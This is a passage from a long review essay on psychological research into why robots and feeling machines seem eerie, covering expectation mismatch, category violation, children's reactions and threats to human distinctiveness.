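Gray and Wegner's account predicts that a robot will be eerier the more it seems to feel. *Now you feel it, now you don't* (Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis, 2016) tested this on 155 people online, who each rated 40 pictures of a robot with a human. Every picture showed the same type of robot, but it might be giving directions in one and a hug in another. Its looks therefore varied much less than its apparent abilities.

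People found the robot less eerie in the pictures where it seemed more intelligent or more capable of emotion, though the link with emotion was very weak. For each extra point of emotional capability on a seven-point scale, eeriness fell by 0.07 points, compared with 0.19 for intelligence. Once the analysis included how animate and how human the robot seemed, emotional capability no longer predicted eeriness.

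In a second study, done in a laboratory, 106 students and university assistants rated 20 of these pictures and 20 matching ones of two humans. The less capable of emotion the people in the pictures appeared, the eerier they seemed, which agrees with Gray and Wegner's finding about the man who couldn't feel. There was no such link for robots.

These studies give stronger evidence that feelings don't always make a robot eerie than that feelings make it less eerie. The researchers didn't assign feelings to the robots at random, and a picture of a hug can make a robot seem both more emotional and more reassuring. The feelings in such a scene are also mostly warm, while the Delta-Cray supercomputer felt hunger and fear. Perhaps people mind a machine's affection less than its needs, but the supercomputer and picture experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

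Even so, one result from the first study by Quadflieg and colleagues fits poorly with expectation mismatch. Robots that seemed more emotional were rated less believable but more likable, and no eerier. If violated expectations caused the unease, the emotional robots should have been eerier. People may have taken "believable" to refer to the staged scene rather than the robot's mind, but the result at least suggests that something can be surprising without being creepy.

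In another experiment, described in *Overcoming the Uncanny Valley*, Koschate, Potter and colleagues seated 44 people opposite Jules, a robot head with hair and lifelike artificial skin. They asked each person to tell Jules briefly about someone's success and someone's failure. For half of the people, Jules looked happy after the success story and sad after the failure story. For the others, it only blinked. On a seven-point scale, uncanniness averaged 4.22 with the emotional expressions and 4.73 without them.

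The difference is moderate (d = 0.60), but the evidence for it is thin. The difference was barely significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' ages (p = 0.048), and a simple comparison of the two averages fell just short of significance. The evidence also comes from a single robot, and the researchers can't tell whether the happy face, the sad face or the apparent empathy helped.

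Koschate and colleagues think that expressions help because a lifelike but unresponsive face reminds people of death. To test this, they asked participants to complete word fragments, six of which could become either a death-related word or a harmless one, such as "coffin" or "coffee". People who had met the unresponsive Jules averaged 4.27 death-related words, compared with 0.95 for those who had met the expressive one. Although the expressive Jules prompted far fewer death-related words, its uncanniness rating was only half a point lower, and the researchers accept that reminders of death can be only part of the explanation.

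They explain the rest of the pattern as an expectation mismatch. People expect feelings from a humanlike face and find it uncanny when none appear, but they don't expect feelings from a computer and find it uncanny when it has them. This would reconcile the findings on Jules and the Delta-Cray. It also predicts that a lifelike robot would be especially uncanny if people knew it had feelings that it couldn't show. The experiment didn't test that prediction or measure whether anyone thought Jules really felt happy or sad. The explanation is also too flexible unless researchers measure people's expectations beforehand, because they can otherwise attribute almost any unease to something being unexpectedly present or absent.

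Psychologists at Emory University have proposed an account closer to the opposite of Gray and Wegner's. They argue that people at first see a mind in a humanlike robot, and that the creepy feeling comes when they stop seeing one and realize the face that seemed alive belongs to an object. The common view, as Emory Magazine's *Uncanny Robots* explains, is that people find such a robot creepy because they see a mind in it.

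This appears to conflict with the hotel experiment. If losing the impression of a mind disturbs people, it is unclear why telling them that the mind isn't there would help. One answer is that the guests heard this before they met the receptionist, so they may never have formed the impression that the Emory account says people lose. Researchers could test this by giving some guests the same explanation only after a few minutes with the robot. On the Emory account, it should then calm them much less, and might even make them more uneasy.

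The two accounts also have different implications for machine successors. If Gray and Wegner are right, people would be uneasy about successors with real feelings as long as they didn't expect machines to feel. If the Emory researchers are right, people would be uneasy about convincing imitations that turned out to have no minds, but a being that had a mind and always seemed to have one need not disturb them. Many people who would accept machine successors would also want them to have real minds, so the second kind of unease would be consistent with what they want.

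### Between human and machine

The category violation account explains eeriness without assuming that people see a mind in the machine. It assumes that people sort what they see into kinds, such as "human" and "machine", instead of placing it on a continuous scale. Most things are easy to sort, but a figure near the border has features of both kinds, so people take longer to decide, change their minds or remain unsure. According to the account, this difficulty is unpleasant, and people experience it as eeriness.

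In a review of earlier work, Ratajczyk describes reasonable evidence that people sort humanlike figures into categories in this way, but much weaker evidence that ambiguity between the categories causes bad feelings. Early experiments with images that blended human and artificial faces seemed to support that link, but later ones gave mixed or contradictory results.

Several other explanations are easy to confuse with this one. One is perceptual mismatch, in which a robot with realistic skin and obviously artificial eyes might disturb people even though nobody doubts that it is a robot. Another is configural processing, which depends on the way people see a face as a whole, including the distances and angles between its parts. In a well-known demonstration, someone turns the eyes and mouth of a photographed face upside down. The face looks almost normal while the whole picture is also upside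 down, but grotesque the right way up, even though the viewer knows all along that it is a human face.

Unlike these rivals, the category account predicts that the eeriest faces should be the ones people find hardest to sort. A study led by Mathur (2019) tested this with 182 images of real robot and human faces. The researchers tracked the mouse movements of 358 participants as they classified the faces, because a hesitant person's cursor tends to swerve toward the other answer. They found an uncanny valley and a border between "robot" and "human", but the least likable faces were not the most confusing ones, and confusion didn't account for the dislike. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of category violation, because the study used real robots and measured hesitation instead of assuming that it occurs halfway along the scale from robot to human.

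Ambiguity may still play some part. In 2017 Strait and colleagues compared people's reactions to pictures of robots that were hard to classify with those to robots that had atypical features. Both provoked aversion, but the atypical features provoked more. So a robot can disturb people when they can't tell what it is, but it can disturb them more when they know what it is and something about it looks wrong.

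Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared nine classes of theory in one experiment. They asked 136 people to rate ten classes of images for eeriness and coldness, and checked which theories had predicted the results. Configural processing predicted eight of the nine significant effects, while category uncertainty predicted only three.

The score is less decisive than it looks, because it depends partly on which predictions the researchers chose to test. MacDorman has also long taken part in this debate. But the experiment used animals, so it can test something that a study of androids can't. A misshapen cat doesn't fall between human and machine, and it doesn't make humans less distinctive. If people find it eerie, some eeriness must have a cause unrelated to either.

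Diel and MacDorman's experiment used still images and did not test two explanations that matter here, threats to human identity and violated expectations about what a being can do. Configural processing did best among explanations based on how things look, but it was not compared with explanations of why a computer that feels hunger is unsettling.

### From faces to minds

Configural processing can't explain the reaction to the Delta-Cray. People who read about the computer saw no eyes or mouth, so nothing could be in the wrong position. Perceptual mismatch in its strict sense can't explain the reaction either, because it concerns visible features. If these two processes cause most of the unease at androids, that unease is mainly a design problem. Engineers could reduce it by correcting a robot's face or building a robot without one, and neither change would affect whether the machine had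 a mind or whether it would make a good successor.

The simple form of category violation doesn't carry over to the supercomputer either. People who read about it knew it was a computer, and its hunger didn't make them wonder whether it was human. A looser form might apply, in which people sort beings into things, which they may use as they like, and someones, whose suffering matters, and a hungry computer fits neither group. But the evidence from faces doesn't support this version. To test it, researchers would have to ask readers whether each described machine is a thing or a someone, measure how long they hesitate, and see whether the machines they hesitate over longest are also the eeriest.

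The man who can't feel is a further difficulty. Gray and Wegner connect him with the philosophers' zombie, an otherwise normal person with no conscious experience. He is obviously human, so he can violate the category only if having feelings is part of what people mean by "human". In that case his lack of feelings also violates their expectations of him, and the two explanations predict the same reaction.

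The broader idea that people react to whether a being's parts fit together applies to minds as well as faces. In the virtual café, players liked the character more when its looks suited the mind they thought it had, but a mismatch did not reliably make it seem eerier. It is therefore too early to conclude that a computer with feelings is creepy for the same reason as a face with badly matched eyes.

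Ratajczyk proposes a different way to keep the idea of a border. "Human" is a group that people belong to as well as a visual category, and a robot close to its edge might seem to threaten the group even if nobody has trouble classifying the robot. In an earlier study of his, people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found the most uncanny character eerier. This explanation could apply to minds as easily as to faces, because a computer doesn't need to look human to have something that people thought only humans and other animals had. But it attributes the unease to a threat to human distinctiveness rather than to difficulty with classification.

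## Children, mind-reading robots and unexpected abilities

If a feeling machine disturbs people because it violates their expectation that machines can't feel, as Gray and Wegner argue, then children who haven't yet formed that expectation should be untroubled, and unease should grow as they learn what machines are like. Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019) later tested this in *Creepiness Creeps In* by showing the Kaspar videos to 240 children aged 3 to 18, most of them visitors to a natural history museum.

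### Kaspar's face at four, nine and sixteen

Each child watched Kaspar for 16 seconds, either from the front or from behind. Nearly all then watched Nao, a less realistic robot that other researchers had used to comfort children during vaccinations. The children said whether each robot was nice or creepy and whether it made them feel weird or happy. Those who chose "creepy" or "weird" then said whether they meant a little bit, a medium amount or a lot. To allow for children who find all robots odd, the researchers subtracted each child's score for Nao from their score for Kaspar.

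They also asked whether the robot chose to move, thought for itself and knew good from bad, and whether it would feel pain if pinched, be afraid if it saw a snake, or get hungry if it missed breakfast. Children who said a robot could think also tended to say it could feel, so the researchers averaged the answers into a single score for how much of a mind each child thought the robot had.

The table gives standardised coefficients, where 0 means no association. In the middle column, a positive number means that Kaspar was creepier with its face visible. In the last column, a negative number means that children who saw more of a mind in a robot found it less creepy.

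| Age | Added creepiness of Kaspar's face | Link between perceived mind and creepiness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| 9 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Brink and colleagues conclude that humanlike robots begin to seem creepy at about nine, the age at which the effect of Kaspar's face becomes statistically significant. But nothing special happens at nine in these data. The analysis fits a straight line, and the published figures imply roughly

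effect of the face = −0.08 + 0.053 × (age − 4)

which crosses zero at about five and a half. The estimate was 0.13 at eight and 0.18 at nine, and a larger sample might well have made the effect significant at a younger age. It is safer to say that the reaction grows through childhood.

The youngest children seemed to understand the questions. In a separate check on 20 three-year-olds, 95% picked the strange toy in one pair as the creepy one, and 85% picked the strange toy in another pair as the one that made them feel weird.

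The link between perceived mind and creepiness fits Gray and Wegner's account less well than it first appears to. Four-year-olds found a robot clearly more pleasant if it seemed to think and feel, as expectation mismatch predicts for children who take such robots for granted. Nine-year-olds already found Kaspar creepier with its face showing, but those who saw more of a mind in a robot still found it less creepy. The fitted link turns positive only at about twelve and a half, and it isn't reliably positive even at sixteen. So something other than a perceived mind probably made the face unsettling to nine-year-olds.

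Brink and colleagues point out that few of the children were in their late teens, and that adults who perceive more mind in a robot tend to find it creepier. The adult results came from a different study with a different scale, so the two sets of results together don't firmly establish a progression from liking a robot's mind to disliking it. The children's results are only correlational, and age, the type of robot and perceived mind together explained 12% of the variation in creepiness. The score for mind combined thinking with feeling, so it can't show which of the two older children stop liking.

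### Inborn alarm or learned expectation

If unease at humanlike robots were inborn, perhaps because it evolved to keep people away from the sick, even the youngest children should feel it. They don't seem to, at least with Kaspar. Expectation mismatch easily explains this, since a hungry robot doesn't violate the expectations of a child who thinks a robot might well be hungry.

But inborn traits can appear late, as adult teeth and beards do. If unease at robots is such a trait, it should appear at about the same age in every society, whatever children there know about robots. Children who mature physically early should also become uneasy early, and growing up among machines that feel should not delay the unease. Expectation mismatch predicts that two equally mature children will react differently if one believes that robots have feelings and the other doesn't. Brink and colleagues couldn't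 make that comparison because they asked children about the robots on the screen, not about robots in general.

Other studies differ on the age at which the reaction starts. Strait, Urry and Muentener, in *Children's Responding to Humanlike Agents Reflects an Uncanny Valley* (2019), tested 80 children aged 5 to 10 and found that they already disliked highly humanlike robots most, although they didn't avoid them as adults do. Chien, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 67 first-graders and 95 fourth-graders rate 12 robot faces and found a valley-like pattern only among the fourth-grade girls, who were nine or ten. The difference between girls and boys would fit an alarm that develops with maturity, but girls of that age may also have learned more about faces or social behaviour.

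Even if the reaction starts early, that doesn't prove it is inborn. *Infants prefer the faces of strangers or mothers to morphed faces* (Matsuda, Okamoto and colleagues, 2012) found that babies preferred a mother's or a stranger's face to a blend of the two. *Ethorobotics* (2017), a review of research on robots and social behaviour, notes that among infants of 6 to 12 months, only the oldest avoided unrealistic faces, and connects this to their experience with human faces. A one-year-old is unlikely to know what a robot is, but has had time to learn what a face looks like.

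Gray and Wegner cited evidence from monkeys as a sign that some of the unease has nothing to do with minds, but that evidence has become less clear. *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions* (2020) confirms that macaques avoid some artificial monkey faces, and more so when the faces move. But in *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley* (2022), Carp, Santistevan and colleagues recorded where eleven rhesus monkeys looked when shown faces at five levels of realism, and found no uncanny valley in their attention.

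All this research concerns faces, and none of the researchers told a child that a computer was afraid and then asked how the child felt about it. The studies of children make a purely inborn alarm less likely, but they don't favour expectation mismatch over the other two explanations, because those also depend on learning. A robot can't threaten a child's sense of what sets people apart until the child has one, and it can't fall between the categories of person and machine until the child has learned to separate them.

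### Learning that robots feel nothing

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) supports Gray and Wegner more directly, though it didn't measure eeriness. In the study, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Drew was a human boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. The children then rated Drew's mental capacities from 0 to 3, and 156 adults did the same.

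Children rated the robot 1.75 for experience, while adults rated it 0.34. Their agency ratings were much closer, at 2.19 from children and 1.79 from adults. In two further experiments, each with about 150 children aged 5 to 10, older children attributed less agency and experience to robots than younger children did, and the decline was steeper for experience.

The adults rated the robot 2.29 points below the human boy on experience but only 0.70 points below him on agency. Gray and Wegner needed this asymmetry but didn't find it in their own survey of 28 people. The choice of questions probably widened the contrast, because the agency items included memory and communication, which computers obviously have. Even so, the result is good evidence that adults find feelings much more foreign to a robot than planning and remembering, and that they acquired this view while growing up.

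Young children's answers call for some caution, because the children also rated the toy bear 1.25 for experience. In the last experiment, where children could keep tokens to exchange for a prize or give them away, some gave tokens to a rock. Reinecke and colleagues accept that some children may have been pretending. If so, the change with age could partly be a change in their willingness to play along.

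### Robots that detect thoughts and emotions

Grundke, Stein and Appel, in *Mind-Reading Machines* (2022), found an exception to the rule suggested by the supercomputer experiment, that emotion in a machine disturbs people and ability does not. The robot was again Ellix, this time with over 100 sensors that observed people's irises, facial expressions, voices and tiny head movements. In one version, Ellix could use these to detect what people think, such as which actions they want to carry out or whether they know the answer to a question. In another, it could detect what people feel, such as whether a question makes them anxious. In a third, it had the same sensors but was just a useful tool for daily life.

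In the first experiment, 335 Americans answered the usual three questions about unease on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.01 for the thought detector, 3.37 for the emotion detector and 3.50 for the tool. The thought detector was reliably eerier than the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. A second experiment with 536 people left out the tool and found almost the same gap between the thought detector and the emotion detector, 4.08 against 3.38 (d = 0.37). The effect was modest, about a third the size of the one Appel and colleagues found for a robot with feelings of its own.

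None of these robots felt anything. The one that dealt with emotions was no eerier than a tool, while an added ability without feelings made people more uneasy. This is consistent with the finding that a feeling computer is eerier than a planning one, because recognising fear is different from being afraid. But unease at a machine's abilities depends on which ability it has, and the 2012 experiment tested only independent action, planning and self-control.

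Grundke and colleagues had predicted the result. They argue that people are used to others reading their emotions but have never had their thoughts read. This extends expectation mismatch from what people expect of machines to what they expect of anyone. Without the extension, a robot that reads emotions should have been eerier than the tool, because that ability is also unusual for a machine. But the extension makes the account harder to test, since researchers can choose after the fact whether to compare a robot with other robots or with people.

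They also suggest that a thought detector takes away control. People can keep a straight face, but they have little practice in hiding their thoughts, and an employer or a court could use the information against them. On this view, the loss of privacy is what disturbs people, so they would still be disturbed if thought detectors were common.

A comparison with the later experiments on Ellix supports privacy as an explanation for the unease. In those experiments, Americans rated a tool version without the set of sensors at 2.40 on the same questions. The tool that watched people's eyes and faces scored 3.50, although it had no special mental ability. Being watched may be unnerving in itself, but the samples and descriptions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

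One result in the second experiment points the other way. People who score high on honesty and humility presumably have less to hide, so the researchers expected them to distinguish less between the two detectors, but they didn't. An honest person may still want to keep their thoughts private, though.

Overall, privacy seems a better explanation than novelty because it covers both the thought detector and the watchful tool, but neither experiment measured how novel or intrusive people found the robots. To separate the two explanations, researchers could describe a robot with an unheard-of but harmless ability, such as sensing the Earth's magnetic field. If novelty causes the unease, people should find that robot eerie too. Researchers could also describe a thought detector that works only for paralysed patients who have asked for it, which would be just as novel but much less intrusive.

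The idea that robots threaten human distinctiveness doesn't explain these results any better. People pride themselves on reading emotions but have never been able to read thoughts, so the emotion detector should threaten human identity more. Yet worries about human identity didn't differ reliably among the three robots. The scale for these worries also included a question about whether the robot would soon dominate humans, so it measured fear of losing power as well as pride in being human.

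### Allies and enemies in the United States and China

All of these eeriness scales measure only how uneasy a person is. Dang and Liu (2021), in *Robots are friends as well as foes*, varied how much of a mind a robot had and asked American and Chinese participants how far they saw robots as allies and, separately, as enemies. A single scale from enemy to ally would put people who see a robot as very much both in the middle with people who see it as neither, though the first group is conflicted and the second is indifferent.

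Robots with greater mental abilities drew more ambivalence, and Americans were more ambivalent than Chinese participants. This suggests that unease can rise without approval falling, but it is not a replication in China of Gray and Wegner's finding, because ambivalence isn't eeriness. Similarly, Grundke found that people felt their status threatened by a machine that did job-related tasks better than they could, but those who felt more threatened were also more willing to interact with it. The machine's usefulness accounted for both reactions.

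A robot with a mind may seem both more of an ally and more of an enemy because a machine that can think and feel could do more good and more harm than a mindless one, whether or not anyone finds it surprising. This explanation is simpler than expectation mismatch, which doesn't explain both perceptions on its own.

The national difference is hard to interpret. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, propose that history, religion and exposure to robots make East Asians more accepting of machines. An effect of exposure would fit expectation mismatch, but much of the evidence comes from Japan, whose robot cartoons and Shinto traditions are weak evidence about China. Dang and Liu's finding also concerns ambivalence toward robots in general. Expectation mismatch would explain it only if a robot's mind added less ambivalence among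 Chinese participants than among Americans, and a difference in overall ambivalence doesn't establish that.

### When feeling machines become familiar

Gray and Wegner's explanation can be put as a formula:

unease = w × |P − E|

Here P is how much feeling a person perceives in a being, E is how much they expect in a being of that kind, and w is how much a mismatch bothers them. For the Delta-Cray supercomputer, P is high and E is close to zero, while the reverse is true for the man who can't feel. Both are low for an ordinary computer and high for a robot seen by a young child who expects robots to feel, so neither case produces much unease.

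On this account, unease at a feeling machine should fade as E rises to meet P, even if the machine doesn't change. Brink and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, suggesting that children who grow up with humanlike robots that have minds may find them comfortingly familiar, while today's adults remain unnerved. The formula also implies that once people expect machines to feel, they should find a machine without feelings eerie, as they now find a man without feelings.

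Familiarity with today's machines should not have this effect. Brink and colleagues cite research that links children's growing doubts about robot minds to their experience with technology. If children learn from ordinary gadgets that machines feel nothing, E falls, and a machine that did feel would shock them more. This may be one reason the evidence on exposure is mixed. In the studies that Yam and colleagues review, people who had met the robot dog Aibo were less negative about robots, but Japanese participants preferred humans to robots just as Americans did, despite having seen more robots. None of those robots could feel, so such studies barely test the prediction. Studies of attitudes don't test it well either. Grundke and colleagues found that a mind made Ellix especially eerie to people who already disliked robots, but people can dislike robots without being sure that they feel nothing.

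A decline in unease would not prove expectation mismatch right, because category violation also predicts a decline, and people warm to many things they meet often. Persistent unease would be more informative. If researchers tracked what people expected of machines and found that those who came to expect feelings were just as uneasy as before, expectation mismatch would be wrong, or at most a small part of the explanation.

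An experiment could separate the effect of expectation from that of familiarity. Two groups would live with the same robot for several months, one believing from the start that it had feelings and the other that it had none. The researchers would then tell everyone that it could feel. If the expectation mismatch explanation is correct, only the second group should become uneasy. If the unease comes from a threat to human distinctiveness, it should appear in both groups, at least among people who think only humans should be able to feel.

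The account would also be weakened if equally surprising abilities produced very different amounts of unease. Its defenders could reply that w is larger for fear or thought-reading than for a harmless surprise such as sensing magnetic fields, but they would then have to explain the difference by what those abilities mean to people rather than by how surprising they are.

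## Empathic virtual characters and the threat to human distinctiveness

If people mind some of a machine's abilities more than others that are just as surprising, the reason may be what those abilities mean to them. Stein and Ohler suggested that an empathic machine is eerie because people think of empathy as belonging to humans. Müller and colleagues cite Stein and Ohler's experiment as support for the idea that machines with minds threaten human distinctiveness, but the support is indirect.

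### One conversation, four descriptions

Stein and Ohler showed 92 people the same pre-recorded virtual reality scene, in which two digital characters have an emotional and empathic conversation. According to Digital Trends, each person received one of four explanations of the scene. The explanations described the characters as either avatars controlled by humans or agents controlled by a computer, and as either following a script or directing their own actions.

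| | Scripted | Self-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People perform lines written in advance | People talk freely |
| Computer control | A program plays back lines written in advance | An artificial intelligence responds on its own |

Participants who believed they were watching autonomous artificial intelligences rated the characters as significantly eerier. Ratings of human likeness and attractiveness did not differ significantly between the groups.

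In the earlier experiments with Kaspar, seeing the robot's face changed both its looks and its apparent mind. Here everyone saw the same faces and heard the same words, so only the explanation could have made the difference. The comparison with the scripted program is also useful because an autonomous program seems to be the source of its own kindness, whereas a scripted one plays back the kindness of whoever wrote its remarks.

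The lack of a difference in human likeness is less informative. If the four groups were equal, each had 23 people, and a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how human the characters seemed.

### From eeriness to a threat

To explain this result, Stein and Ohler argue that people who think an artificial intelligence is producing the conversation credit it with emotions and an understanding of others. They propose that empathy and social cognition are particularly human traits, so a machine that has them challenges humanity's position as the "pride of creation", and people experience that challenge as eeriness.

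In the experiment, the explanation people received affected how eerie they found the characters. This doesn't show that they considered empathy uniquely human, felt that humanity's position was under threat, or were uneasy for that reason. Stein and Ohler present the link to distinctiveness only as a possibility.

The conversation was also empathic in all four versions, with no comparison in which two autonomous programs discussed a neutral topic such as train times, so the unease could be a response to machines that act on their own, whatever they talk about. This is a serious alternative because Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, found that describing an AI as autonomous made AI seem more threatening than describing it as sentient did. Expectation mismatch would also explain the result, because few people in 2017 expected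 a computer to hold an unscripted conversation about feelings.

The effect also didn't appear in the later game of twenty questions in a virtual café, where players found their opponent about equally eerie whether they thought an AI or a person controlled it. The opponent said little about its feelings beyond being glad to have managed something, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. The effect may depend on how much empathy people witness, or on whether they watch a conversation or take part in one.

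### Robots that look too human

Ferrari and colleagues did measure the threat, though they varied robots' looks rather than their minds. In their first study, 182 Italians saw photographs of a mechanical robot, a humanoid with a recognisable body and face, or an android built to look like a person. They rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7, including that the robot seemed "to lessen the value of human existence" and that it would soon control humans.

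On a scale where 4 was neutral, average agreement that the robots would do damage was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The difference between androids and mechanical robots is about 0.74 standard deviations, similar to the effect that describing the robot Ellix as having a mind had on how eerie Americans found it. On average, people disagreed that androids would do damage, though less firmly than they did for the other robots. Ferrari and colleagues write that people judged the introduction of androids to be harmful on average, but the averages in this study don't support that.

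The second study added three statements about whether a type of robot blurs the boundary between humans and machines. Fifty-one psychology students, all but two of them women, rated each type. Ratings of blurring averaged 1.73 for mechanical robots, 2.72 for humanoids and 4.47 for androids. Damage ratings rose in the same order, reaching 4.16 for androids. In a mediation analysis, blurring accounted for part of the difference in damage ratings.

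That is what the distinctiveness account predicts, but the questionnaires made this result more likely. One of the three statements used to measure how human a robot looked was that it looked "too much like a human", which is already a complaint. People who dislike androids would agree with it and also expect androids to do damage, even if their dislike had nothing to do with a blurred boundary between humans and machines. The questions about damage also mixed fears of losing human value with fears of losing control. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the different fears were highly correlated and followed the same pattern.

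The researchers manipulated the robots' looks but only measured the threat to identity, which they correlated with expected damage. Eeriness was not the outcome in either study. To find out whether the sense of threat has any effect, they would have had to raise or lower it while people looked at the same robot.

Perceived feelings did not explain why androids seemed more damaging. Hardly anyone in the study thought that a robot could feel, and even the androids averaged only 2.39 out of 7 for experience. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much a robot with feelings would threaten human identity.

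In the last of their three repetitions of this research, with 67 students, Müller and colleagues found a somewhat larger role for perceived minds. Androids scored 3.68 points higher than mechanical robots on the blurring scale. In separate analyses, looks accounted for almost the whole gap, perceived experience for 0.89 points and perceived agency for 0.54. The previous study, with 60 students, had found no such role for experience. The researchers suggest that people may struggle to imagine that a robot in a picture has a mind.

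Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors. Groups tend to react harshly to people who falsely claim to belong. In one study the researchers cite, gay participants thought a straight man who claimed to be gay blurred a boundary that mattered to them. An android could similarly pass as human, so Ferrari and colleagues consider marking androids with a tattoo or special clothing, although they doubt this would be enough.

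The comparison brings out two ideas in the distinctiveness account. A machine might threaten people by passing for one of them, or by having something they thought was theirs alone. A tattoo would help only with the first threat. Nobody would mistake the Delta-Cray supercomputer for a person, so only the second threat could explain unease at it. Yet most of the evidence from photographs concerns machines that could pass for human.

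### Identity, jobs and safety

Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish threats to what makes a group distinctive (identity threat) from threats to its safety, jobs or resources (realistic threat). Someone who fears that robots will take their job or injure them may not care whether humans are special. Ferrari and colleagues' scale combines both kinds of threat.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured them separately. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with a robot. Some viewers saw Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of its designer, and others saw Nao, the small humanoid that Brink and colleagues compared with Kaspar. Half of each group learned that new robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis,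 chess and problem-solving, while the other half learned only that robots could do these things.

Viewers then answered five questions about each kind of threat from robots in general. The questions on realistic threat covered topics such as job losses and safety. One of the questions on identity threat was whether advances in robotics challenge "the very essence of what it means to be human". The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

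| Robot in the interview | What viewers heard about ability | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android | No comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Nao | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Nao | No comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

Only the robot with both a human appearance and superior ability stood out. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that such a robot forces people to redefine what a human is, because neither looks nor ability would set humans apart any longer. People who learn that Nao plays chess better than humans can still distinguish themselves by appearance, because Nao is a small plastic robot.

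But realistic threat followed the same pattern, even though a lifelike face doesn't make a robot better at taking somebody's job. Perhaps people can more easily imagine competing with a robot that looks human. Or perhaps the film made people generally more wary, and this showed in their answers to whichever questions they were asked. The two kinds of threat had a correlation of 0.65, so they shared about 42% of their variation.

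The published correlations allow a further check. Support for robotics research had a correlation of −0.45 with realistic threat and −0.30 with identity threat. A partial correlation estimates how closely identity threat (I) goes with support (S) among people who feel the same degree of realistic threat (R):

r(IS, given R) = (r(IS) − r(IR) × r(RS)) / √((1 − r(IR)²) × (1 − r(RS)²))

= (−0.30 + 0.65 × 0.45) / √(0.5775 × 0.7975) ≈ −0.01

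The corresponding figure for realistic threat is −0.35 among people with the same degree of identity threat. So people who worried more about human identity were less keen on robotics research, but apparently only because they also tended to worry more about jobs and safety.

Identity threat may still matter. If feeling less special leads people to think that robots are dangerous, controlling for perceived danger hides part of the effect of identity threat. The researchers also asked about taxpayers' money, and on that subject people naturally give more weight to job losses than to the essence of humanity. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of treating opposition to robots as wounded pride.

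A year later, the same group studied autonomy in *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017). They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. Some participants were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat of both kinds, had more negative attitudes toward them, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of perceived threat statistically accounted for the effects on attitudes and opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger of the two.

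A machine that can ignore orders unsurprisingly raises worries about safety. The description combined independence with possible disobedience, and it would be useful to know how people react to a robot that makes its own decisions but always stops when told to. As in the 2016 study, the researchers manipulated what people believed about the robots but only measured identity threat, so the link between identity threat and negative attitudes remains a correlation.

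In Stein and Ohler's virtual reality study, the self-directed AI was more autonomous than the scripted one, and in Złotowski and colleagues' experiment autonomy increased fears for safety as well as for identity. Stein and Ohler interpret the unease as a response to a machine that shares the human capacity for empathy, but people might equally have been uneasy about a machine that nobody was controlling. The difference matters to someone deciding whether machines should succeed humanity, because better control over the machine could answer only the second objection.

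### People who think humans are unique

Another way to test the distinctiveness account is to compare people. If a machine is eerie because it makes humans less special, those who care most about humans being special should find it eeriest.

Ratajczyk looked for this in an experiment that preceded the game of twenty questions. Participants met four characters in a virtual café, either in virtual reality or on an ordinary screen. The characters ranged from clearly robotic to clearly humanlike. The moderately humanlike one was the eeriest, and the display made little difference. People who believed more strongly that human nature is unique found that character eerier, but their belief made no such difference to how they saw the other three.

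The distinctiveness account predicts that belief in human uniqueness should matter, but not that it should matter only for characters that look partly human. A character that looks completely human threatens human uniqueness more, so it should trouble believers most. Believers may have treated it as a picture of a person. Or people who believe in a fixed human essence may draw a sharp line around the human category and dislike anything on the boundary, which would be closer to category violation. Ratajczyk also measured the beliefs rather than changing them, so some other trait that goes with them could be responsible.

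The experiments with Ellix by Grundke and colleagues fit the distinctiveness account less well. Attitudes to technology had the most effect on how people reacted to the robot's mind, while monotheistic religiosity and the tendency to see human qualities in objects had little. If that account were right, people's ideas about humanity should have mattered more than their feelings about machines.

Religiosity is a poor measure of how threatened people feel, however. An atheist may care deeply about human uniqueness, while a devout person may be so sure that only humans have souls that no robot could shake the belief. The café study has the same problem, because believing that humans are unique is different from fearing that they may not be, and someone certain of human uniqueness would have no reason to feel threatened by a talking machine.

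Researchers could get around this by changing people's sense of distinctiveness instead of measuring their beliefs. Half of the participants would first read a convincing essay about ways humans will remain unique, and the other half would read an essay on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then read about either a computer that feels or one that doesn't. If a threat to distinctiveness causes the unease, the reassuring essay should narrow the difference in unease between the two computers. Unlike the statement guests heard at the hotel in Sasebo, the essay would not change what participants expect of machines.

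### Changing the definition of human

People can also protect their distinctiveness by changing their idea of what makes them human. Social psychologists have found that groups who feel too similar to other groups try to restore the difference, and people could respond to machines in the same way.

Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect in a 2023 paper of that name. They used 20 human attributes. People think AI shares some of these, such as the use of logic and language, and consider others distinctively human, such as personality, morality and relationships. In the main test, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read either an article on "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who had read about AI then rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than those who had read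 about trees did.

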